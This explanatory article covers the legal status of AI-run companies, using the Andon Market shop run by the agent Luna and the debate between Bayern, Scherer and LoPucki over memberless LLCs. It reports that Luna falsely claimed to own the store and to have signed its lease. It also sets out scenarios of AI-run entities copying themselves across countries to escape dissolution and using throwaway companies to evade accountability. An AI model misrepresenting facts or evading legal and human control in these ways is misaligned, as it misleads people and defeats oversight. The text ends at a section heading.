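# AI-run companies: their legal status and rights, and the risk that they are used for crime

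## What an AI-run company is and what legal personality gives it

An AI-run company is a legal entity in which an AI system makes the business decisions, whether or not the company has a human owner. A company can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Company law developed on the assumption that people would make a company's decisions. AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps without routine human direction, can now make some of those decisions. This raises questions about who may run a company, who pays for the harm it does, and whether a company with nobody in charge would be useful to criminals.

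An AI agent called Luna already manages a small shop in San Francisco. The shop, Andon Market, opened in the Cow Hollow neighbourhood in April 2026 and sells books, candles, board games and art prints. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from the AI company Anthropic. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how AI systems behave when they run businesses, gave Luna $100,000, a company credit card and internet access, and instructed it to set up a shop that would earn money.

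Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, haggled with suppliers, and ordered the internet connection and the alarm. It wrote a job advertisement that drew over 100 applications, interviewed about 20 people by video call with its camera off, and hired two, according to NBC News' *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?* It told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked.

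Apart from some of Luna's own statements, the evidence indicates that Andon Labs owns Andon Market. Luna writes "I own this store" on the shop's website. In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, it first claims to own and operate the business, then a few answers later describes it as "fully owned by Andon Labs Inc." Luna's statements are unreliable, since it also falsely told NBC News that it had signed the lease. Andon Labs co-founder Axel Backlund told Good Morning America that he and his partner, Lukas Petersson, signed the lease, which legally needed a handwritten signature and a notary. People at Andon Labs also opened Luna's bank account and still approve significant purchases. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Andon Labs, not Luna, employs the shop's workers. Andon Labs is therefore the tenant and the employer,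 and a supplier with an unpaid invoice would have to sue Andon Labs.

In August 2026 the shop dismissed a worker who had been late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. According to Stan, Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and judge whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, so in law an employer ended a contract on the advice of its software.

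Petersson nonetheless exaggerates in speaking of businesses with no human "decision-makers". An SFGate reporter, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), complained that Luna needs people to rubber-stamp every decision, but this is also an exaggeration, because nobody at Andon Labs told Luna to sell candles. The same reporter found in September that the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 and that revenue was far below the cost of running the model. These losses are weak evidence about what better agents could do, because Andon Labs chose Sonnet 4.6 over a stronger Anthropic model, partly for its price.

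### Tool, manager or legal person

Luna advertises the shop as "AI-owned", and reporters mostly describe it as "AI-run". These are different legal arrangements, and both differ from an ordinary company that uses AI.

Most companies use AI as a tool. A shopkeeper, for example, asks a program for a sales forecast, reads it and sets the price. Existing legal rules work well for this, even when the program closes the deal by itself, as programs already do when they trade for their users. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for American states, makes such deals valid without treating the program as a person. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, compares the program to a pen, whose slips bind the writer.

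In an AI-run company, the AI system decides what the company will buy, sell and promise, while the company remains the legal person. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a start-up that comes close to this. The founder hires no staff and uses several AI agents, one to research the market, one to build a prototype and one to prepare a pitch to investors. After the first instructions, nobody supervises them. The agents might buy data, negotiate a licence to use an invention, or sue a supplier who fails to deliver. Since the agents are not legal persons, the company or the founder would have to be the party to any contract. The agents could still break a website's terms of service or mislead an investor. Kolt therefore calls them "de facto" subjects of law, meaning that their actions comply with or violate the law whatever their legal status.

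Andon Market falls between these two arrangements. Luna decides most of what happens in the shop, but the legal entity is Andon Labs, whose human founders can overrule Luna or switch it off. The shop would become an AI-run company if the founders moved it into a separate entity and gave Luna final authority over it, but using a more capable model would not change the shop's legal position.

If an AI system such as Luna were itself a legal person, it would own the candles, owe the rent and appear in court under its own name. Today, AI systems remain "tools and property", in Chesterman's words. In 2017 Saudi Arabia gave "citizenship" to a humanoid robot called Sophia, which Chesterman regards as a publicity stunt. That same year, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause.

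One difference between an AI-run company and an AI that is a legal person is what happens when the software is replaced. If Andon Labs swapped Claude for another model, the lease and the employment contracts would stand, because Luna is not a party to any of them. If Luna were the legal person, a court would first have to decide what Luna is. It might be the model, which thousands of other customers also use, or the stored memory and instructions, or one running copy. A company doesn't raise this problem, because an entry in a state register fixes its identity.

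### Legal personality as a bundle of powers

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties in its own name. Human beings are natural persons and have this status because they are human. Juristic persons (Chesterman writes "juridical") are non-human entities, such as companies, religious bodies and governments, that receive this status from the law. The powers that matter most for business are owning property, making contracts, suing and being sued.

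An entity can have some of these powers without the others. A child can own a house but can usually back out of a contract to sell it. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person so that human guardians could protect it, not so that it could trade. In Roman law, a slave was not a legal person, yet under an arrangement called *peculium* could do business as something more than the master's agent. Chesterman takes this example, with some distaste, from earlier writers on AI. One of them, Ugo Pagallo, describes *peculium* as a sort of "proto-limited liability company".

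So the question of whether an AI should have legal personality is several questions, whose answers can differ but affect one another. Chesterman points out that if a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to claim damages from the car. Being able to sue the car would help the pedestrian only if the car also had property or insurance.

Legislatures confer legal personality for two kinds of reason, which Chesterman calls instrumental (the status is useful to others) and inherent (the holder deserves it). Companies have it for instrumental reasons. It lets a business outlive its founders, and it lets a customer sue one defendant instead of several hundred shareholders. Animal rights campaigners have argued for personality on inherent grounds, mostly without success. New York courts accepted that the chimpanzees Tommy and Kiko were intelligent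 but refused to treat them as persons, reasoning that rights come with duties that a chimpanzee cannot bear. Critics replied that infants cannot bear duties either. Disputes over AI-run companies are mainly about whether legal personality would be useful, and a person can take any side without believing that an AI system has feelings.

An older disagreement about what a company is bears on whether one could exist without people. The aggregate theory treats a company as shorthand for a group of human beings who have agreed to act as one, so a company without human beings is close to a contradiction. The fiction and concession theories trace the company to the state, as the United States Supreme Court did in 1819 when it described a corporation as "invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". On this view, a legislature can create a company with nobody in it whenever it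 likes. Realists hold that companies develop interests and an identity of their own, which leaves some room for an organisation that carries on after its people have gone. Chesterman rejects the comparison between companies and AI systems, because people can trace a company's decisions back to human agents and shareholders, whereas an AI system's actions may be opaque even to its makers. That is a strong objection to making an AI a legal person, but less clearly an objection to an AI-run company that has a known human owner.

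These theories have settled little in practice. The philosopher John Dewey observed a century ago that courts and legislatures manage without agreeing on one. What a company may do depends on the rules for forming and running it, and several of those rules presuppose a human being.

### How a company acts, and where the law assumes a person

The first human involved in a company is the person who must sign its founding document and file it with a registry before the company can exist. The company then has owners, who in a corporation are the shareholders. A shareholder may be another company, which may belong to a third, but regulators and banks expect the chain to end in at least one human being. This person, called the beneficial owner, ultimately owns or controls the business, even if the register lists other names.

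Shareholders elect directors, who take the main decisions and appoint officers to run the business from day to day. Delaware, the legal home of more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*), requires by statute that every director of a corporation be a natural person. Directors owe the company duties of care and loyalty, and shareholders can sue a director who breaches these duties. The threat of a lawsuit deters someone with savings and a reputation to lose, but Luna has neither.

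A company does its everyday business through legal agents, who are people with authority to bind it. An AI agent is not automatically an agent in this sense. Authority can be actual, because the company granted it, or apparent, because the company led an outsider to believe the agent had it. If a human shop manager with an undisclosed spending limit of $100,000 orders $120,000 of stock, the supplier can usually hold the company to the order, provided it had no reason to suspect a limit. The company can then dismiss the manager or sue them for the loss. Petersson told NBC News that Luna has a cap of about $100,000. If Luna exceeded it, the supplier's claim against Andon Labs would look much the same, but Andon Labs would have nobody to recover the money from.

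Some steps require a human body or a human identity, such as the lease on Union Street and Luna's bank account, which people had to open.

Limited liability means that when a company cannot pay its debts, its owners normally lose no more than they invested. It lets people invest in a business without risking their homes, but creditors and accident victims bear the loss when the company runs out of money. If owners abuse this protection, a court can set it aside and make them pay, which is called veil piercing. Courts typically do this when owners used the company for fraud, or treated its money as their own and left it too poor to meet its debts. This remedy works only if the company has an owner with money to take. Chesterman fears that giving AI systems legal personality would extend the same protection to the engineers who build them and then disclaim control.

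Criminal law also assumes that companies act through people. Most serious crimes require mens rea, a guilty state of mind such as intent or knowledge, and a prosecutor who charges a company usually looks for that state of mind in one of its employees or managers.

Much of the argument about AI concerns the limited liability company, or LLC, an American business form that is more flexible than the corporation. It combines limited liability with great freedom over internal rules. Its owners, called members, may run it themselves or appoint managers, and a private contract called the operating agreement sets out who decides what. Delaware allows another company to manage an LLC, so the manager need not be a human being. It is disputed whether software can also fill that role, and whether an LLC can continue as a zero-member LLC after its last owner has left.

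A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that acts through programs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. Its participants usually make decisions by voting with digital tokens, and the programs carry out the result. Quinn notes that several American states have passed laws recognising DAOs, but the people who hold the tokens still do the voting.

Slashdot reported in September that Andon Labs is opening the platform behind its businesses to anyone who wants to hand a company over to AI agents, so these questions will soon concern more than one shop. Five views of how the law should respond have emerged. Some lawyers think that software can already run a company, because an operating agreement can oblige an LLC to do whatever a program decides. Others want legislatures to bar such companies because they could break the law and leave nobody to punish.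 Supporters of a draft bill in Delaware want the state to create and supervise a special form of company with an AI manager. A fourth group argues that AI systems would have less reason to turn to violence if they had rights of contract and property, because they would then have something to lose. A fifth, which includes Chesterman, would create no new legal person for now and would keep people liable, with strict duties to oversee their AI systems and money set aside for the harm these might do.

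## The view that company law already lets software run a company

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University who trained in computer science, has argued since 2014 that American law already allows software to run a company with no people owning or controlling it. He says state LLC statutes are so permissive that a lawyer could set up such a company today with ordinary paperwork. He does not ask legislatures to recognise AI systems as persons.

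Bayern came to the question through Bitcoin. A program cannot easily open a bank account, but it can hold and spend bitcoins, because the Bitcoin network checks only for the right cryptographic key. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, Bayern (2014) imagined software that runs a network of vending machines, collects the takings and pays people to restock them. This software could be rich but would have no legal standing, so it could not own the machines or enforce a contract with a supplier. An LLC would give it that standing. The legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen had already described a company without owners in 1986, when he imagined a corporation that buys back all its own shares.

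### The four steps

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the technique as follows:

1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it will take whatever actions a particular program determines.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC the equipment that the program runs on, and any intellectual property rights that would restrict its use.
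4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the LLC with no members.

Suppose Andon Labs wanted its San Francisco shop to own itself. It could move the inventory, cash and lease into an LLC, write an operating agreement under which the LLC buys, sells and hires as Luna directs, and then resign as the member. The LLC, not Luna, would own the assets, and Luna would still not be a legal person, but nobody inside the company would have the authority to overrule it. The third step would be harder for Luna than for the simple programs Bayern had in mind, because Luna runs on a model that belongs to Anthropic and the LLC would have to keep buying access to it.

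Nobody disputes the first step, and an LLC can plainly own equipment. The argument depends on the second step and, above all, the fourth.

### Why an agreement can follow a program

Contracts often make a duty depend on a fact outside the contract. A house buyer, for example, may agree to pay only if an inspection is satisfactory. Bayern, in *Business Law Beyond Business* (2021), points out that the duty to pay could just as well depend on the output of a program that collects inspection data. Businesses already pay owners according to formulas that only software can work out, and these payments are binding even if no human follows the calculation.

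An operating agreement can use the same device for every decision a company makes. Bayern (2016), in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, calls agreements "isomorphic with algorithms", meaning that both have the same structure, a set of rules that turns a given state of affairs into a result. An agreement can therefore specify a legal consequence for any output a program can produce. Bayern's one condition is that somebody could prove to a court what the output was. For an AI agent such as Luna, the agreement might treat only orders recorded in a particular log as decisions of the company.

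Bayern's scheme avoids the legal limits on who can be an agent or manager, because the software holds no office. The LLC acts under its own agreement, and the program's output only triggers the act. The Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, treats a computer program as an instrument of its user, so a program cannot be anyone's agent in law. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* notes that even a firm that is not a corporation may appoint only legal persons as managers, which still excludes bare software. Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a more ambitious idea, in which an AI would itself be the managing member of a Wyoming DAO. Unlike Bayern's technique, this would require the law to accept software as a member.

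The program also need not be intelligent or conscious, because the agreement refers to an output, regardless of what produces it. Bayern's examples include a program that brokers cloud storage and even a dog, which could control an LLC if the agreement specified conditions that a dog can trigger. He deliberately avoids any test of intelligence. The legal scholar Lawrence Solum concluded in 1992 that theories of personhood could not settle the status of AI, and proposed waiting until everyday dealings with such systems raised the question. Bayern thinks that the philosophical questions are too hard and that a legal system that waits will fall behind. The program does need some practical competence. If somebody sues the company and nobody answers, the court can give judgment against it by default, so the founder might keep a lawyer on retainer with the sole power to defend lawsuits.

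Lauren Scholz has suggested that agreements that defer to algorithms may be too indefinite for a court to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce far vaguer agreements and that the drafter can add as much detail as a court might want. His reply seems right for a program with a narrow job. An agreement binding a company to whatever a general-purpose AI agent decides would be a harder case, though a judge could still look up what the agent had ordered.

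### When the last member leaves

An LLC cannot ordinarily last long without members. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a model statute, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act (RULLCA). Under RULLCA, an LLC dissolves after "90 consecutive days during which the company has no members", a rule that on its face would apply to a self-owning shop.

Bayern answers that the founder can opt out of the rule. Some rules in an LLC statute are mandatory, while others are defaults that apply only if the operating agreement does not replace them. RULLCA's list of mandatory rules includes dissolution by court order but not the 90-day limit. Bayern acknowledged in 2014 that the omission might be an oversight. That is unlikely, because the official comment on the act's 2013 revision describes the whole dissolution section as default rules, except for the provisions on dissolution by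 courts and state officials.

Bayern, in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (2019), finds even more direct support in New York law, which lets an LLC go without members for 180 days "or such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement". Virginia sets no default time limit.

Legislatures had ordinary reasons for these provisions. Parents might put the family's assets in an LLC and provide that, after both have died, the children have thirty days to become members. Nobody would want the company to dissolve during that time because it had no owner. Lawyers also form "shelf" companies and keep them until a client needs one, which is why RULLCA and Virginia's statute both allow an LLC to be formed with no members.

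This is a strong reading of the text, and a very strong one for RULLCA. But the family company and the shelf company are both empty only until somebody takes over. Bayern and his co-authors acknowledged in 2017 that the technique would indefinitely prolong a condition that lawmakers meant to be temporary. A New York judge could accept an agreement that set a ten-year period and still hold that a "period" has to end.

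Bayern's second answer is that a dissolved company continues to exist while it is wound up. This can take years, during which the company can still sue, collect debts and sell assets, possibly with the program still in control. This answer is weaker, since winding up is meant to settle a company's affairs and would not help a shop keep trading.

### Scherer's critique

Matthew Scherer, who first replied to Bayern in a series of blog posts in 2017, made the fullest case against the technique. Bayern's reply quotes Scherer's 2018 paper, *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, as saying that "an LLC ceases to be an LLC once it becomes memberless". New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", and Scherer infers that an organisation with no members cannot be an LLC. He adds that the statutes assign management to members or managers, which presupposes that there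 are some. He also takes the New York act's use of "him or her" for a manager as a sign that the legislature expected humans to have ultimate control.

Bayern has good replies to these textual points. New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and another section of the same act provides for LLCs that temporarily have no members. RULLCA defines a member-managed LLC as any LLC that is not manager-managed, so the label does not prove that a member exists. Companies have managed other companies in New York for decades, and nobody has read the pronouns "him or her" as forbidding it.

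Scherer's broader objection is that courts would reject the result as absurd, even if the wording of the statute allows it. Bayern takes this more seriously, and says he would give up a literal reading that led to bad results. He asks how the question would reach a judge. Suppose a robot has its LLC buy a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours find out that a robot controls the LLC and sue. It is unclear what legal wrong they have suffered, or what the judge should order, since the seller can hardly recover the house and keep the money. If the LLC ran an online service, it might have completed millions of transactions before anyone challenged it.

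The example shows that courts would hesitate to undo past deals, but not that they would let the company continue. A judge could let the sale of the house stand and still order the LLC to wind up, and Bayern accepts that a state can sue to dissolve an LLC.

Scherer also appeals to the purpose of law, citing a dictionary that defines law as ordering "human activities and relations". Bayern first answers that human relations include people's dealings with things they build. His better answer is that a company without members can still serve people, so law can exist for people's benefit without requiring every company to have members. He imagines a company that awards grants to anyone who produces a mathematical proof that a computer can check. Its founders might leave the awards to software so that none of them could favour a friend.

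No court is known to have ruled on a memberless company run by software, so Bayern and Scherer are both predicting how one would rule. Bayern's argument about the text is more convincing. Scherer's prediction about judges is harder to dismiss, because the first such case might well involve a company that had cheated somebody, which would give the court a practical reason to find the company defective.

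### Companies whose owners have no power

Bayern has other designs in case the fourth step fails, including one that uses two LLCs. The founder forms both, gives each an operating agreement that defers to the program, makes each a member of the other, and withdraws from both. Each LLC then has one member, so the 90-day rule never applies. American corporation statutes discourage this kind of circular ownership by barring a subsidiary from voting its shares in its parent. LLC statutes generally don't have this ban, and neither LLC would need to vote anyway.

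Another design keeps human members but takes away their power. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, strangers to one another, who each accepted a small payment to join. Any new decision or change to the operating agreement needs the consent of 990 members. The founder pays 20 of them a little more to promise always to vote no, which caps the yes votes at 980. The program then runs the company, and the members can never gather enough votes to stop it. Bayern calls such obstacles "vetogates", a term from political science for the points at which opponents can block a bill.

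A simpler arrangement would also work. Four people who like the idea could remain as members, require their unanimous consent for any interference with the program, and sign contracts not to interfere or seek dissolution. Keeping a single founder as the only member would be weaker, because by default a sole member can rewrite the agreement and take the money. RULLCA offers a remedy by allowing the agreement to require an outsider's approval for amendments.

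Members of a deadlocked LLC may ask a court to dissolve it, but judges rarely do so. A New York appeals court has held that deadlock justifies dissolution only if the company cannot function under its operating agreement. If a program runs the company smoothly, as the agreement intends, it would be hard to describe the company as deadlocked.

This is the strongest part of Bayern's case, because it does not depend on how a court reads the dissolution rules. It also makes such companies hard to ban. A ban on memberless LLCs would not apply to an LLC with four passive members, and a ban on passive members would affect many ordinary investors. The drawback for the founder is that the company still has human members on record, whom an investigator could find and question, even if they knew nothing.

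Bayern also argues that a ban would fail because people could evade it. Operating agreements are private, so a founder could hide one, rewrite it during a lawsuit or invent a member. That may be true, but the argument is about enforcement and would apply equally to tax law, so it does not help to show that the companies are lawful.

He adds that one permissive state would be enough for all of these designs, because under the internal affairs doctrine other states normally apply the law of the place where a company was formed to its governance.

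### Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom

The technique works less well outside the United States. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, Burri and colleagues, 2017) compared American law with that of three European countries and concluded that none of the three has a form as flexible as the LLC.

The German counterpart is the GmbH, which dates from 1892. At least one person must form it, but it can later lose its only member, for instance by inheriting that member's shares. German scholars have debated this *Keinmann-GmbH*, or no-man company, since 1915, when Max Hachenburg argued that it could survive indefinitely. Most now believe that it can exist only for a transitional period before dissolution. One of their main reasons is that a company without members has no body that can make decisions. Bayern and colleagues observe that an autonomous system could make them, but conclude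 that a human member would have to stay as a chaperone. German law allows only natural persons to be directors of a GmbH.

Switzerland is stricter still, requiring every private-law entity to have a governing body made up of human beings. Neither a Swiss corporation nor a Swiss LLC may own all of its own shares, even through a subsidiary, so the circular design fails too. Human directors could let an AI system manage the business, but the courts might then treat its decisions as the directors' own and hold them liable. A shareholder could promise to cover the directors' losses.

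A Swiss foundation, or *Stiftung*, fits better because it is a fund dedicated to a purpose and never has members. It must have at least three trustees, all human, and a public authority supervises it permanently. Its purpose can be eccentric but must benefit somebody. A foundation that ran a free data archive would probably qualify, but one whose AI system worked only for its own sake might not, for lack of beneficiaries.

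In the United Kingdom an ordinary company needs at least one human director, so software cannot run one alone. A limited liability partnership (LLP) has no board, and its members may themselves be companies. Bayern and colleagues describe two ways to put software in charge of an LLP. In the more cautious one, two corporate members agree that the LLP will treat an autonomous system's acts as its own, then leave the daily business to the system. If those members are British companies, each will still have a human director.

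In the bolder version, both members withdraw at the same moment. British law makes a member personally liable for letting an LLP trade for more than six months with fewer than two members, but here no member would be left, and the LLP would not dissolve automatically. The authors doubted that the LLP would last. A creditor could ask a court to wind it up, and the registrar might eventually strike it off because nobody could approve its accounts. They knew of no litigation on either version.

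The study describes the law as it stood in 2017, but it narrows Bayern's thesis considerably. The claim that software can run a company with no person inside it applies mainly to American LLCs. In Germany and Switzerland, an AI system could make most of the decisions, but the company would still need someone who could be sued or dismissed.

### What the software would gain, and why Bayern is not alarmed

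The technique removes people only from inside the company. Regulators could still fine the company, customers could sue it and the state could dissolve it. Limited liability does not protect members from liability for their own wrongdoing, so a founder who negligently released a dangerous system could have to pay for the harm. Bayern remarked in 2014 that a selfish developer would gain little from setting up such an LLC.

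He also does not claim that the company would have constitutional rights. Bayern and colleagues sketch how courts might approach that question. A court could grant the company every right that other companies have. It could grant none, on the ground that companies hold rights only because people act through them. Or it could protect the company's property but not its speech in elections.

A more practical difficulty is that nobody could change the operating agreement if circumstances changed. If it named a particular model and the developer withdrew it, the company could not lawfully act unless the founder had provided for a successor. The 2017 study adds that such a company would need programmers, who might become the only people with real influence over it, although company law gives them no role. The founder could therefore unintentionally create a company with a hidden human controller,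 who is harder to regulate than an ordinary owner.

The first reason Bayern gave for wanting such a company was that it could charge less. Vending machines with no owner to enrich could sell snacks at lower prices, much as cooperatives and mutual insurers do without outside shareholders. A founder might also want such a company because they distrust their successors. The 2017 study gives the example of a hypothetical archive of web pages, similar to the Internet Archive, that software would maintain forever, without a board that could lose interest in it.

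His most sympathetic case is a woman with mild cognitive impairment who has a pension of $120,000 a year and is about to accept a legal guardian. She will then lose the power to make contracts, so she first assigns the pension to an LLC whose operating agreement obliges it to follow her wishes. Her guardian controls the rest of her affairs, but she can still spend her own income through the LLC. Here the LLC follows a person's wishes, but the same legal mechanism would empower a program. A legislature that abolished the mechanism to stop AI-run companies would also take away this use.

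Bayern, in *Autonomous Organizations* (2021), argues that companies run by non-human agents are less frightening than they first sound. Other readers of his work disagree, including the law professor Lynn LoPucki, who saw a threat to human survival, a reaction Bayern calls "honest horror". Bayern is calmer partly because lawyers once regarded the single-owner company as a dubious trick and now form such companies every day. He also distinguishes the abuse of a company from its structure. Anonymous buyers have used conventional LLCs to hide who owns expensive flats in New York, and the usual response is to demand disclosure, not to call the LLC absurd.

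He thinks the law needs some changes. In 2014 he proposed that the state allow memberless LLCs if each paid an annual fee, kept a digital address for legal papers and satisfied court judgments as a condition of staying in business. By 2021 he was suggesting that public records should track the people who act for companies, and that lawmakers should reconsider when those people are accountable under civil and criminal law.

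Legislation has moved some way toward Bayern's view. Reyes (2021) reports in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* that several states had changed their business laws to accommodate firms that operate entirely through computer code. Bayern cites Vermont, which in 2018 created an LLC that may be governed "in whole or in part" through blockchain technology. Such laws make it harder to argue that legislatures would find control by software unthinkable, but a law that permits governance by code does not necessarily permit a company with no members.

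Gervais and Nay (2023) brought the idea to a wider scientific audience with *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law*, an essay in *Science*. They argue that non-human entities which no human directs may soon enter the legal system as a new "species" of legal subject, and that the law is better prepared for them than many people believe. *With AI Managed Corporations on the Horizon*, an account of the essay by Vanderbilt Law School, where Gervais teaches, treats the zero-member LLC as an existing legal framework. In an opinion piece for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, Gervais and Nay give the example of a firm whose partners have all died, and concede that legislators were probably not thinking of AI.

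Bayern mostly asks what the statutes permit, whereas Gervais and Nay want to use them for safety. They would rather put AI systems inside a legal form than ban the development of powerful AI. A company gives an injured person or a regulator something to sue. They also want developers to build legal rules into AI agents and to train other AI systems to check that the agents comply. A program with no legal form, as Bayern's first vending machines might have been, would be harder to pursue. But an injured person gains little by suing a company that has no money, and neither RULLCA's default rules nor Bayern's four steps require the founder to leave any in the company.

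## The view that AI-run companies would be dangerous and should be barred

Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, accepts much of Bayern's legal argument. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki doubts that an LLC can last without members, but agrees that two LLCs that own each other would probably satisfy the law in nearly every American state. Bayern recommended experimenting with such companies before regulating them, but LoPucki thinks people should not allow the experiment and worries that they may be unable to prevent it.

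LoPucki calls these companies algorithmic entities, meaning legal entities in which an algorithm makes the decisions without human participation. A person may have written the algorithm, as long as that person can no longer change it. Andon Market would not qualify today, because its founders can overrule Luna. It would qualify if they used Bayern's technique to make the shop own itself. His argument therefore concerns companies that no person controls, and much of it would not apply to an AI-run company with an active human owner.

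### What a company adds to the software

Software can do serious harm with no company behind it. In LoPucki's example, a program encrypts people's files and demands a ransom, which it can collect in bitcoin. It then has trouble spending the money, because it needs a legal identity to lease a building, open a bank account, sue a supplier or order goods from Amazon.

A company gives the program a genuine identity that anyone can obtain lawfully. The program can send a different employee or lawyer to every meeting without arousing suspicion, since ordinary companies do the same. If it posed as a human being instead, creating the false identity would itself be a crime, somebody could expose it at any time, and business partners would eventually expect to meet the person. Criminals already launder money through chains of companies, and a criminal program could too.

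Somebody would still have to set the company up, and LoPucki thinks several kinds of people would. Terrorists might want a fundraiser that nobody can arrest. A rich person might want a way to promote an unpopular cause, or manipulate their descendants, after their own death. Some people would do it out of curiosity, just as others have written computer viruses that earned them nothing. A founder might also hope to avoid liability by telling the program only to maximise returns and then giving up control. If the program later committed crimes, prosecutors might be unable to prove that the founder had intended them, though they could perhaps bring a lesser charge of recklessness.

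### What removing the people adds

Bayern argued that an autonomous company can do little that software could not already do with the help of one willing person. Companies own most AI systems, and their managers can let the software make every decision. LoPucki replied that a company with nobody in control may be more ruthless, and is harder to deter and easier to copy.

LoPucki argues that AI-run companies would be ruthless because software lacks sympathy for people unless its makers build it in. Even a very unscrupulous manager would refuse to do some things, whereas a program might consider anything that served its goal. How ruthless the software is depends heavily on how developers build it, and LoPucki was writing before today's language models, whose developers train them to refuse many harmful requests.

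Deterrence works on people because they have something to lose. A government can threaten a company's controller with prison, and friends and relatives can make the controller ashamed. Someone who plans a bombing may die in it, whereas an algorithmic entity would risk only the resources it spent. LoPucki concludes that nobody can deter such a company from its goals, "as distinguished from particular means of achieving them". He seems not to notice how much this qualification concedes, since most law regulates means. If a company's goal is profit, the law only needs to deter it from seeking profit by fraud, and a large enough fine might do that.

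The argument from copying is stronger because it does not depend on what the software is trying to do. A program can form a new company and copy itself into it. LoPucki writes that this can take as little as an hour and cost as little as $70, but probably not both at once, since Delaware's one-hour service costs $1,000, according to his footnote. If copies run companies in three countries, a court order that dissolves one company does not affect the other two. A person who wanted the same protection would have to recruit and trust other people to run the extra companies, because a court would have a reason to treat companies run by the same person as one.

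Copies in several countries also protect an AI-run company against new laws. Suppose ten countries are each considering a ban, and each has a 90 per cent chance of adopting it. If a company has a copy in every country, an average of one copy would survive. If the ten decisions are independent, the chance that at least one survives is about 65 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a company in a single country.

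### Why he expects crime to come first

LoPucki predicts that algorithmic entities will succeed earliest and most in crime, terrorism and other antisocial work. He lists three advantages they have over businesses run by people: they react faster, they lose no knowledge when staff leave, and nobody can meaningfully hold them responsible. The first two would help any business, but freedom from punishment helps only a business that breaks the law, so these companies would have their largest lead over human competitors in crime.

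His most alarming example, which he takes from speculation among bitcoin enthusiasts, is a program that brokers assassinations. It would match customers with human killers and launder its fees through layers of companies, while an anonymous LLC hid where the program was running. The police could still arrest a killer, but the killer would have no employer to identify.

LoPucki's argument shows that algorithmic entities would have their greatest advantage over human competitors in crime, but not that most of them would turn to it. Legitimate markets are much larger, so a modest advantage there could earn more. LoPucki offers no case of an algorithmic entity that committed a crime, so he bases his prediction on incentives alone. His prediction is more convincing for the founders he describes who want to do harm, since they would choose crime even if legal business paid more.

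### Four weaknesses in company law

LoPucki identifies four features of company law that would make such companies hard to stop. One is that software can control almost any kind of company, not only an LLC. Bayern had thought software could not control a corporation because a corporation's directors must be human. LoPucki noticed that Delaware lets a corporation's charter eliminate the board. To test this, he formed BA 230 Corporation, whose charter provided for no directors and appointed an LLC as manager. Delaware granted the charter, later accepted a tax report that named no director, and in August 2017 still listed the corporation as in good standing. However, Delaware's acceptance of these filings does not establish that the arrangement is valid, and a court might find that it is not.

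LoPucki also surveyed eight legal systems outside the United States, including those of Germany, Japan and the Cayman Islands. None allowed companies without members, but all eight allowed the members to be companies themselves. Several required a human director or representative. Bayern and colleagues treated such requirements as a serious obstacle in Germany and Switzerland. LoPucki thinks they matter less, because an algorithmic entity could hire a nominee director, a person who lends their name to a company and follows instructions. Directors owe their company independent judgement, but there is a well-established trade in nominees who do as they are told. Journalists found two people each listed as a director of more than 4,000 companies.

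Second, companies can change the law that governs them without moving their operations, by merging into or selling their assets to a company formed elsewhere. Third, governments often do not know who controls the companies they charter, so they could not tell which ones had no human controller. Finally, governments earn money from chartering companies and compete for the business, which discourages any one of them from adding restrictions.

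LoPucki wants governments to prevent or control algorithmic entities by regulating the design of advanced AI, prohibiting algorithms from controlling companies, making every company disclose its beneficial owners, and automating international cooperation so that investigators can trace money in real time. He doubts that they will act soon enough, because secrecy protects many powerful people. He adds that algorithmic entities could themselves oppose these measures. The United States Supreme Court held in *Citizens United* (2010) that corporations may spend money to influence elections, and an algorithmic entity might do so anonymously. LoPucki therefore thinks governments must act before such companies become rich.

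Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, takes these ideas further in *Human Indignity* (2018). He points out that a founder could build any idea into the program that runs a company, such as a religion, an economic doctrine or the aim of subjugating humanity. He calls such an idea a "selfish meme", because the company would spread it whether or not it benefited anyone. A very capable AI could also attack the legal system as hackers attack computers, by finding unnoticed loopholes or overwhelming opponents with lawsuits. It could set up a "suicidal corporation" to commit a crime and then cease to exist, which would shield the company that created it.

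Yampolskiy also fears that AI-run companies could become extremely wealthy. He calculates that $1 million, invested for 150 years at the average return of the past century, would grow to $1.6 trillion before inflation. That figure holds only if the company pays out nothing and no government taxes or dissolves it in that time. The suicidal corporation is a more immediate concern, since it requires only cheap company formation and a program that will make use of it. Like LoPucki, Yampolskiy doubts that enough countries will change their laws.

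### Hoel and Aguirre on machine corporations

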